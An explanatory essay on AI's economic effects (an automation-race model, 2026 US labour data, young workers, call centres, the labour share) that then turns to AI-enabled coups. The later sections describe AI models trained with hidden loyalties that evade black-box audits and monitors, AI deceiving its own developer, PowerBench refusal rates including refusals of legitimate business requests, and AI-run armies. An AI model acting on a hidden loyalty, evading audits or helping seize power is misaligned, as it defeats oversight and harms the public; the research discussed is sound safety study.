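### Why firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why sensible firms might still lay off workers even if they can all see that the layoffs will destroy the customers they depend on.

Suppose many identical firms sell to the same customers. Each job pays $100, and AI can do it for $30, saving the firm $70. Converting a task to AI also costs money, and each task is harder to convert than the last. When a firm has automated 10% of its tasks, the next one costs $10 to convert. When it has automated half, the next one costs $50.

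A displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 through a new job or benefits. The worker would have spent half of the remaining $70 on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. But the firm that laid the worker off loses only its own share of that. With 100 firms sharing the market equally, it loses 35 cents, and its rivals lose the rest. Each of N firms therefore keeps automating until the next conversion would cost more than $70 minus its own lost sales:

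share of tasks automated = (70 − 35/N) / 100

If the firms could decide together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%. This table shows the results for different numbers of firms, with profit measured per original $100 job.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Change in profit | Workers' income compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$6.13 | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$4.59 | 63% |
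| Very many | 70% | $0 | 51% |

When very many firms race to automate, owners end up no richer than they were before AI, and workers lose about half their income. No firm can improve matters by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales and it would save nothing on its own wages. An agreement among firms to limit automation would not hold either, because each firm would do better by breaking it.

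Firms can even end up worse off than before. If AI cost $70 instead of $30 and were effortless to install, each replaced job would save $30 and destroy $35 of sales. Any two or more firms would still automate everything, and each would lose $5 per job. If effortless AI cost $30, full automation would also be most profitable for the industry as a whole. The worst case in this simple version is therefore AI that is only slightly cheaper than people. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume AI produces more per task than a worker, excess automation grows again because each firm also tries to take its rivals' customers.

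The monopolist automates half as much as the competitive industry because it bears all the lost sales itself. This is little reason to favor concentration among AI owners, because the monopolist in the model employs people and sells to them. A company that sells AI to thousands of competing shops earns more when the shops automate more, and it loses few sales of its own when their former staff buy fewer groceries. The model also fixes each firm's output, so the monopolist can't do the usual harm of restricting output to raise prices.

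### How far the trap depends on its assumptions

The model holds output fixed, and prices fall until customers have bought all of it. The losses are in money, so people whose incomes fall less than prices can buy more than before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates such gains when AI raises output. The model therefore gives a reason why firms might automate too much, but it doesn't show that the economy would shrink.

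The basic version also assumes that wages never change, that owners spend nothing in the industry, and that the money firms pay for AI does not come back to them as sales. The paper relaxes the first two assumptions. If layoffs push wages down, replacing people saves less, and firms automate less. But the excess automation disappears completely only when wages have fallen nearly to the cost of the AI, $30 in the example, so workers would keep their jobs but lose most of their pay.

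If owners spent half of their profits in the industry, a market with two firms would automate about 47% of tasks, down from 52.5%. A market with very many firms would still automate 70%, because each firm would get back almost none of what its own owners spent. The paper includes neither a central bank nor ordinary business investment, and these turn a slump into a boom in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

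Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that a tax on each automated task would slow automation, but a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not slow it at all. This is because they model basic income as a fixed sum that adds the same amount to demand however many people firms lay off, so it has no effect on the decision to automate the next task. They say this result doesn't apply to every kind of basic income. A payment that grew as firms automated, or that went only to displaced workers, would reduce the sales lost with each job.

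If payments replaced all of the lost income, for instance, the $35 loss would disappear. Firms would still automate 70% of tasks, but that would now also be the most profitable level for the industry as a whole. Even a fixed basic income adds to total spending in the model, so it could help prevent a slump without changing how much firms automate.

### How fast is too fast?

Neither model deals much with speed, which is central to Citrini's story. Chen (2026) models a very similar spiral in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, and calls the model a stress test, not a forecast. In the model, AI takes over tasks, new tasks for people appear, and weak sales push firms to automate faster. The labour share holds up if new tasks appear quickly enough, and falls to a lower, stable level if they appear too slowly. Above some critical rate of AI progress, it falls to zero unless the government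 intervenes.

Chen also notes that many of the top fifth of US earners do the kind of office work that AI is learning fastest. This group does between 47% and 65% of consumer spending, by the estimates Chen cites. This supports Citrini's claim that white-collar layoffs would reduce spending out of proportion to the number of jobs lost.

There is reason to be cautious about the critical rate. The formula in the paper's short proof appears to imply that faster displacement is stabilising, which is the opposite of what the text concludes. The model also ties the two groups' spending together in a way that nothing in real economies requires. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar, owners must spend exactly 10.

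### What would make a slump last

Bad timing alone could cause a short slump. The data-centre boom currently adds to demand, and the danger may come when it ends, as Krugman's example from the 1990s suggests. If firms stopped building while they were still replacing workers, consumption and investment would fall together. Governments often take a year or more to agree on a response, and heavily indebted families could default in the meantime.

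A slump lasting many years would require much more. Firms would have to keep most of their savings from automation as profit, and owners would have to go on neither spending nor investing it. The central bank would have to be unable to cut interest rates because they were already at zero, or unwilling to cut them because of inflation. The government would also have to refuse, year after year, to send people money or subsidise their jobs. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, owners would lose from this refusal too, since they receive $40 in the slump and about $47 in the boom. This gives them a selfish reason to support a recovery, although they might prefer lower interest rates to a subsidy they have to pay for.

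That reason weakens as the economy nears full automation. In the country with 99,000 chips, workers earn only 1% of total income, so demand would hardly change even if they stopped spending. Owners could buy nearly everything the economy produced, whether luxuries for themselves or more data centres and power plants. Output could then keep growing even if nobody else could afford much of it.

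## What has AI done to jobs and pay so far?

The United States has so far had neither a wage collapse nor a demand slump. Unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefits, where layoffs usually show up first, dropped to 181,000 in Thanksgiving week. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that this was the lowest since 1969, though the holiday reduced the count a little.

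Other November figures were weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, although economists had expected them to add 90,000. Hourly pay was 3% higher than a year earlier, the smallest rise in almost six years. Inflation is above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, so an hour's pay buys less than 1% more than it did a year earlier.

The loss of 6,000 jobs means little by itself, because a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The yearly averages are more useful. Employers have added about 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024.

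### Immigration, retirement and data centres

AI is only one influence on these figures. The Trump administration has restricted immigration and baby boomers are retiring, so fewer people compete for work. Some economists think unemployment would now stay level even if employers created almost no new jobs. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who aren't looking for work, and 178,000 people left the labour force in November. So a 4% rate is weaker evidence of demand for workers than it would have been a few years ago.

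AI also creates jobs, many of them in manufacturing and construction. The Hindustan Times (2026) reports that data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace a year earlier. Factories cut 113,000 jobs in 2025 but added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026. Over the same periods, construction firms cut 4,000 jobs and then added 95,000. The two sectors account for 23% of the 861,000 jobs created in those ten months. Data centres explain only part of this hiring, but some of these jobs will probably go when the building boom ends. Healthcare, which is growing because the population is ageing, accounts for more than a third of the jobs created.

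The evidence from office work is mixed. Professional and business services have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025, which is hard to reconcile with mass replacement of white-collar workers. But the information sector, which includes software publishers and media companies, lost about 33,000 jobs between August and October. Its layoff rate reached 2.7% in October, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). Layoffs across the whole economy were at their lowest in more than two years.

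### How two forecasts are doing

Citrini's scenario had US job openings falling below 5.5 million in October 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.7 million that month, 40% more than Citrini's figure, according to a release quoted in EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). Openings fell to 6.9 million in March, a month after Citrini published the scenario, but by October they were at their highest since May 2024.

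Job openings have increased, but hiring has not. Employers hired 5.37 million people in October, about 100,000 fewer than in September. The Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026) describes a "low-fire, low-hire" market, in which people with jobs are mostly secure but job seekers can struggle.

Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. About 19 months have passed since then. Unemployment had not jumped by May 2026, the earliest date in his forecast, but the latest date is May 2030. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong because he said only that this "could" happen.

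| Forecast | Due | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Citrini: job openings below 5.5 million | October 2026 | 7.7 million (October 2026) |
| Citrini: US economy in recession | Second quarter of 2027 | Growing at 4.3% a year (July–September 2026) |
| Citrini: unemployment of 10.2% | June 2028 | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| Citrini: labour share of 46% | June 2028 | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | 4.0% (November 2026) |

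Citrini was clearly wrong about job openings, the only forecast in the table with a firm date that has passed. The labour share has moved furthest towards its forecast.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

National averages can hide large losses in a small group. The most detailed evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used these records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

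Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more off, which helps explain how benefit claims can be so low while graduates complain that they can't find work. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and other jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where, judging by conversations with Anthropic's Claude, people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

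The shortfall is too small to have much effect on national unemployment. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of this age group in 2022, and the age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. The missing jobs therefore come to about 1% of all jobs in the sample, and some of the people who would have filled them found other work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Since mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. About 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. The result changes little when the analysis allows for interest rates or remote work, or leaves out technology firms.

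Adjusting for education makes more difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the fall since November 2022 shrinks from 18% to 9%. It is hard to know which figure is better. AI may be especially good at what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect. But the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would have hurt them even without AI.

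It is also unclear how well the result applies outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 percentage points by 2024, too small to distinguish from zero. The comparable gap in ADP's data was 13 points. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. This suggests the decline is real in the offices where AI is most useful, but much smaller across the whole economy.

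The headline number is also calculated differently now. An earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported a 16% decline after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the new results, that such estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the model. They now lead with the unadjusted gap, so the new 19% figure is comparable with the earlier 15%, not the 16%.

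Other figures suggest that new graduates are struggling. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR (2026), Stanford's institute for economic policy research. In October, the rate for all graduates aged 25 and over was 2.6%. SIEPR also found that personnel managers see AI's effects more in firms merging roles and avoiding hiring. Not every firm is cutting junior jobs, though. The head of Bartesian, a Chicago company that makes cocktail machines, told the Associated Press that AI lets him hire juniors in place of senior executives, who have fallen from 50% to 10% of his staff in five years.

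### Studies that find no loss of jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for signs that workers were moving out of the occupations most at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations stayed largely stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. This is good evidence against mass displacement up to August 2025. But a test of the whole workforce could easily miss a change affecting 1% of it, so the result is compatible with the ADP findings.

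The business blog Digital Applied (2026) summarises two more studies of this kind. Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory detected no rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 employees at 7,000 firms and found no significant effect on wages or hours. Their data cover the tools people adopted in 2023 and 2024, which were far less capable than today's.

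AI may have held down pay without reducing employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no effect on employment, but real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations that use AI heavily. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

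This is almost the reverse of the ADP result, where employment changed and pay did not. The difference may partly be because Edlich and Slok pooled workers of all ages, which would hide job losses among the young. ADP's clients also include relatively few shops, hotels and restaurants, and Edlich and Slok found by far the largest pay effect among service workers, at 24.3%. But it would be surprising if AI had hit service workers hardest without affecting top earners. Low-paid workers got unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could produce the same pattern.

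Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews recent studies and says it is too early to claim that AI is harming particular groups. It still seems too early to blame AI, though the evidence that young office workers are struggling has become stronger.

### Layoffs, and leavers whom nobody replaces

Companies cited AI in about 121,400 announced job cuts in 2026 up to November, compared with 54,800 in all of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, cited in Mint's *Corporate-speak is masking the impact of AI on job losses* (2026). Employers lay off or dismiss about 1.6 million people every month, so the cuts blamed on AI make up less than 1% of the total over ten months. Most of the cuts blamed on AI were at technology companies, but in November Procter & Gamble and Allstate also linked large cuts to AI, at least indirectly. Andy Challenger told Marketplace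 that this could be a sign that the trend is spreading.

Layoff announcements are a poor measure of job losses from AI because they can overstate or understate them. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting to weak sales. Others avoid mentioning AI because the public dislikes layoffs attributed to it, and Mint lists euphemisms they use instead, such as "delayering".

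Companies can also shrink without laying anyone off. About 2.1% of US employees quit each month, so a firm with average turnover that didn't replace those who quit would lose more than a fifth of its staff in a year. The bank Wells Fargo, whose chief executive called attrition "our friend", had 8% fewer employees in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Low layoffs therefore don't rule out a fall in demand for workers. But if many firms stopped replacing workers who quit, total hiring would drop sharply, and so far it has only been sluggish.

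### Call centres

Answering customers' questions was one of the first jobs that chatbots could do. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce analytics company Revelio Labs, estimates that employment in the world's call centres is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such falls since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest.

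The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in line with other office work. After ChatGPT's launch, it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. Only 10.8% of call-centre workers there who change jobs move into work such as technical support or software, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. So far, this looks like the painful transition described at the start, with losses of a few per cent spread over almost three years.

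Industry figures from the Philippines are more positive. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that a trade group there counts 1.68 million full-time employees and that the number is rising. A wider count by another industry body nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million (Fortune, 2026). Both bodies have an interest in making the industry look healthy, but their figures could be right even if the world total is falling, because rich countries may still be moving work to the Philippines.

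Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist, notes in the same article that unemployment fell between 2021 and July 2026 from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from about 7% to 6% in India. He argues that AI would have hurt those countries first if it were displacing office workers on a large scale. But the comparison starts during the pandemic, so much of the improvement is probably recovery from it.

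### The labour share is at a record low

US workers received 52.8% of national income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the figure in a speech covered in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market* (2026). For decades after the Second World War, the share was between 60% and 65%. It began to fall in 2001, so AI can't have caused most of the decline, but the fall was especially steep over the past year. Barr said measurement problems account for some of the decline, but that the downward trend is clear even after adjusting for them.

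If the share fell steadily in Citrini's scenario, it would have dropped from 56% in 2024 to 51% by mid-2026. If Barr and Citrini use similar measures, the real share has fallen about two-thirds as fast, but without the mass layoffs that drive the decline in Citrini's scenario.

Labor's share of income can fall without layoffs if output grows faster than pay. Total private-sector pay rose by about 4.5% in the year to October, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics index of weekly payrolls. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September after adjusting for inflation, or more than 6% without the adjustment. Fornaro and Wolf's model has two possible outcomes, a slump and an investment boom, and the United States has so far had the boom.

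When labour's share of income falls, most of the gains go to the rich. According to Barr, the wealthiest 1% of US households own about a third of the country's wealth and the bottom half own 2%. So far, then, the national figures support concern about owners' growing share of income more than concern about mass unemployment, although AI's role in either is uncertain.

### Why have more capable systems changed so little?

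AI has improved much faster than these figures have changed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Timing explains part of the gap. The ADP data end in June 2026, the Yale data in August 2025 and the Danish data in 2024. All three measure the effects of earlier systems that failed at most freelance work, so they can't show what employers will do with current systems.

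Unreliable AI may also save no work until its success rate passes a threshold. Suppose a company has 100 projects that take a person ten hours each, and checking an AI's attempt takes one hour. The company has the AI try every project, and staff check the results and redo the failures. At a success rate of 2.5%, this takes 1,075 hours, compared with 1,000 hours without AI. At 41.3%, it takes 687 hours. AI saves this company time only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time, and every improvement beyond that reduces the need for staff. Employment could therefore change little until AI passes the threshold, and then change quickly.

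Most organisations have also barely changed how they work. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Low adoption protects jobs for now, but it also means most of the effect of existing AI may still be to come.

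### Could calm figures come before a collapse?

The figures so far are strong evidence that AI had not displaced a large part of the US workforce by late 2026, but much weaker evidence about the next few years. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise before they collapse, so one would expect ordinary pay growth at this stage whether or not a collapse follows.

Unemployment can also rise quickly from a low level. In the United States, it rose from 5% in December 2007, when a recession began, to 10% in October 2009. If something similar happened now, the Federal Reserve would have room to cut its main interest rate, which investors expect to be about 4.1% after this month's meeting. But it might hesitate because inflation is above target and rising.

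Hiring would probably weaken before unemployment rose. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because of higher interest rates and partly because companies will use more AI. A more specific warning sign would be a large employment gap between slightly older workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 5% to 7% relative to the least exposed, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two ADP samples.

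## How could control of the most capable AI become control of a country?

Nobody has yet used AI to seize a government, so this harm can't be measured with data like payroll records or unemployment claims. The case for taking the risk seriously rests on an argument about why seizing power is hard today and a few experiments with existing models.

### Rulers depend on people who can refuse

Even a dictator depends on other people to collect taxes, run ministries and guard the palace. They can refuse orders, carry them out slowly, resign or talk to the press, so a ruler has to keep enough of them satisfied. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence spreads power through society. AI that could replace soldiers, officials and workers would remove that dependence.

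More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but coups are very rare in mature democracies. Some needed few troops, because soldiers don't want to fight each other and tend to side with whoever seems to be winning. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967. In a country like the United States, soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a plotter would struggle to look like the winner.

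Holding power also takes cooperation. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that met so much discontent that it gave way to a more democratic one. He suggests that with capable enough AI, the officers might have replaced the people whose cooperation they needed.

Democracies more often fail from within. An elected leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes the remaining checks one by one. Some scholars call the last stage of this process an executive coup. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office, and by 2020 it was an authoritarian state. A leader who takes this route also needs other people, including officials willing to carry out dubious orders and supporters who want a public justification for those orders.

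Forethought's argument concerns AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and it could control robots that do a soldier's job. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three things that could then let a small group take over: AI workforces that obey one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

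### AI that openly obeys one leader

An AI system's "loyalty" here means whose instructions it follows when they conflict with the law or with somebody else's instructions. A head of state might demand this loyalty openly. A president, for example, could insist as commander-in-chief that military AI follow presidential orders, just as soldiers do. But soldiers can refuse illegal orders, whereas Forethought notes that existing military AI follows instructions and leaves the legal judgment to human operators. If armies kept that practice after replacing the operators with robots, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

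Davidson thinks this might even be legal in the United States. The people who wrote the Constitution meant to limit the president's control of the military, but they didn't write rules for a robot army.

Training the robots to follow the law would help, but in a constitutional crisis a court and a president may disagree about what the law requires. A robot may also lack the information to judge whether an order is legal. A government that fears losing a war may not wait for these questions to be settled.

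Governments often have too few civil servants to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI labour, a leader could have every opponent investigated for minor offences and leave allies alone, without asking any official to take part.

Much of this would happen in public, so judges, legislators, officers and journalists would have time to object. Davidson replies that noticing may not be enough, because a president who claims lawful authority and has already beaten other opponents could win this dispute too. That is convincing for a country whose checks are already weak, but less so for one whose courts and generals still act independently.

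Using robots in place of soldiers to seize a country would also require that capable military robots exist. Metaculus forecasters, cited by 80,000 Hours, gave a 30% chance that at least one G20 country would deploy a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Deploying one such weapon is far short of replacing an army's soldiers. But Forethought points out that a plotter might need to control only part of the armed forces, provided the rest did not intervene.

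### Hidden loyalties

The head of an AI company has no lawful authority over soldiers or officials, and so could hardly ask for open loyalty from the AI they use. A hidden loyalty would avoid this problem, because the AI would do its job well and seem to serve its users, perhaps for years, while furthering one person's interests.

Hundreds of people work on a leading AI model today, and some of them would probably notice if an executive tried to make it secretly loyal to that executive. If AI did the research instead, one executive could give the instruction without any employee seeing it. Each generation of AI would then help build the next and could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that governments and armies use.

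Relying on employees to refuse to take part would be unwise. In an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson gives the example of Volkswagen, where a team designed software that made cars run cleanly only during emissions tests, even though this was plainly illegal.

However, a hidden loyalty would have to survive every later test. Somebody might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model, or search the old training records. Armies would also use hundreds of specialised systems rather than a single chatbot, and their own engineers and contractors would check the designs, partly because armies already worry about foreign spies. Davidson accepts that secretly controlling all these systems might be impossible.

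*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested how hard such loyalties are to find, using small open models built to secretly favour one politician in narrow circumstances. When auditors could only question the models and didn't know which politician to ask about, none of five standard techniques exposed the loyalty. When they knew the name, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others. Reading the training data worked better. Most of the samples that an AI monitor rated most worrying were planted ones, although the sample sizes were small and the monitor was less precise when planted examples were rare.

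Davidson said in April 2025 that trying a huge number of inputs would probably reveal a hidden agenda in the systems of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that auditors also need access to the training data, which an executive with something to hide would have good reason to withhold. Their results don't refute Davidson's claim, because they collected only 30 answers per test and didn't try methods that look inside a model.

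### How a lead of months could become decisive

Forethought expects access to the most capable AI to narrow, so rivals may not have equally good systems with which to keep each other in check. Few companies can afford to build the most capable systems, and within a company the chief executive may demand access that staff don't have. Davidson estimates that if a leader diverted 1% of the computing power behind such a system, that share could do the work of a million talented people planning how to gain power.

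An intelligence explosion could greatly widen the gap between companies. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B and both advance at the same speed. A's AI then becomes able to do AI research, and A's progress speeds up tenfold. B reaches the same point six months later and speeds up too. It is still only six months behind, but A's lead now equals five years of progress at the old speed.

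A could still fail to gain control in this example. If automated research made progress only 1.5 times as fast, A's lead would grow from six months' worth of progress to nine, which is unlikely to be enough to control a country. If progress soon reached a limit, B would catch up. Even if research went ten times as fast, B would match each of A's systems six months after A built it. A would therefore have to use its advantage quickly, or extend it by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or accelerating further.

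Experts disagree about how strong this feedback will be. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress two years after AI reaches human level.

Close rivals would help in other ways. Davidson suggests that two companies with similar capabilities could inspect each other's AI for hidden loyalties, and that an army could let one company's system control a robot and let the other's shut it down. These checks would do less to stop a president who could demand obedient AI from both companies.

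A better AI has to affect the physical world before it can defeat an army. Davidson thinks a leader with exclusive access to it would more likely use it to get loyal AI into existing institutions than to build a separate force in secret. He says the secret force depends on more speculative claims about what superintelligent AI could achieve with a few factories.

### Outgrowing the world

An AI owner could also become so rich that institutions no longer mattered much. 80,000 Hours estimates that a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI could make trillions of dollars a year. It could then influence politicians more easily, and a government that drew most of its revenue from such a company would have less reason to serve anyone else.

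In the extreme case, which 80,000 Hours calls "outgrowing the world", one country or company becomes much richer than everybody else combined. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the most that any country has today. If it grows at rate g and the rest of the world at rate r, the ratio between the two economies after t years is:

country's output / rest of world's output = (1/3) × ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^t

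The country has half of world output when this ratio reaches 1, and 99% when it reaches 99. The table uses 18% growth, the rate in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, and a faster rate of 30%.

| Country's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to half of world output | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% a year | 3% a year | 8 | 42 |
| 30% a year | 3% a year | 5 | 24 |
| 18% a year | 15% a year | 43 | 221 |

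A company would have further to go to reach half of world output. If it started at 0.6% and doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, it would take about eight years.

The last row of the table shows how much depends on the rest of the world staying slow. Several things could prevent that:

- Other countries could copy the technology, or hire or bribe people who understand it. The leader would have to keep its secrets for decades.
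- The leader would probably want to trade. Selling AI abroad would speed up growth elsewhere, while refusing to sell would mean giving up income.
- Companies within the leading country would compete for foreign customers and push prices down, so foreigners would keep more of the gains. Davidson thinks a democratic United States would be unlikely to stop this, although a dictator might.
- The leader might still be too small. 80,000 Hours says it would need more than half of world output at the start. Otherwise the other countries, trading among themselves, would still form the larger economy.
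- Groups inside the leading country might fear that one of them would later use the same strategy against the others.

Control of the whole world's economy therefore looks very unlikely within ten years. But a company could have great influence over one government with far less than 99% of world output. 80,000 Hours also mentions a race to claim resources in space, but is unsure whether arriving first would give any lasting advantage.

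### Interfering with what people can see

Most people would lose from such a concentration of power, so they have good reason to unite against it. 80,000 Hours describes several ways AI could stop them from realising this in time. Companies and governments could keep their best systems secret. Events could move so fast that only people with those systems could follow them. The AI advisers everyone else relied on might give advice that favours the companies that built them, whether or not anyone intended this. A group with much better AI could also lobby each legislator individually, with arguments, money and help with re-election.

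Using AI to influence what people believe is the least studied part of the argument, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. It probably wouldn't concentrate power on its own, but it would make the other routes easier. For example, a voter who asks an AI adviser about a merger between two AI companies may be using one of those companies' products. It is not yet clear how persuasive AI can become, and people with good AI of their own might find abuses easier to spot.

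### Company leaders, heads of state and generals

The head of an AI company would have the best AI before anyone else who might try to seize power. But that person would need hidden loyalties or enormous wealth to turn it into control of a country, and either might fail. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He thinks this is partly because weapons have needed soldiers and partly because armies buy from several suppliers. Neither obstacle would remain if one company's AI designed and ran most of a country's weapons.

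A head of state has lawful authority and can act openly, but does not usually control the best AI. A government could gain that control by demanding access for national security reasons, or by merging the leading companies into a single state project. Davidson thinks rulers such as those of China and Russia are especially well placed, because they have already removed most of the checks on their power. AI would make their existing control harder to challenge.

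Military officials already command armed forces, and with AI they could need to persuade fewer subordinates. Senior officers might also be among the few people with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools. But they depend on outside companies for the AI and lack an elected leader's claim to legitimacy, which may be why Davidson spends less time on them in interviews.

Davidson finds the possibility that other countries would intervene one of the less convincing reassurances, because foreign pressure has rarely reversed coups, even in weak states, and few governments would attack a country with nuclear weapons.

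### Would the AI go along with it?

Developers could train AI to refuse to help someone seize power, as a conscientious soldier would. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 American and Chinese models refuse requests for help gaining power. When the user wanted to take power from somebody else, the models refused 23.6% of the time on average. They refused 13.8% of these requests when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society.

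These refusal rates are less alarming than they sound, because none of the requests involved illegal means. Taking a licence from a competitor counts as taking power, and a business would have little use for an assistant that refused to help with that. The models seem to distinguish ordinary ambitions from larger ones. But average refusal rates for requests that shift power ranged from 1% to 35% across models, so a user could pick a more compliant one. Martorell and colleagues also sent only single messages and switched off the models' reasoning, which in a preliminary test of eight models made refusals less common.

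Refusals by AI models would do little to stop the people Forethought worries about most. Employees of AI companies can already use versions of their models with few safety restrictions, and a chief executive or head of state could demand the same access.

An AI might also disobey for reasons of its own. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, suggested to Davidson that this is a reason for hope, because an executive who has built AI that can hide its true loyalty from everyone else should worry that it is hiding something from the executive too. Even a 5% chance of that might deter somebody who already has a comfortable life from trying to seize power.

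Davidson replies that the executive would probably have better tests than outsiders, and would already trust the AI enough to sell it. Training the AI to pass outsiders' tests would not show that it could pass the executive's. But he concedes that a plotter would need to spread the AI faster than competitors spread theirs, which would be reckless for anyone seriously worried about losing control of it. That risk would deter only a plotter who took it seriously. An overconfident one might seize power and then lose it to the AI.

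### How likely is it?

Davidson has discussed the chance of a small group using AI to seize control of the United States in at least three interviews. He told 80,000 Hours in the April 2025 interview that any specific percentage would be made up, but that he couldn't confidently put the chance below 1%. The Future of Life Institute released another interview in July, which also appeared as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. In it, he guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years was about 10%, compared with about 2% from political trends alone. He gave 10% again on AXRP in August, without a time limit, and called it "very made up".

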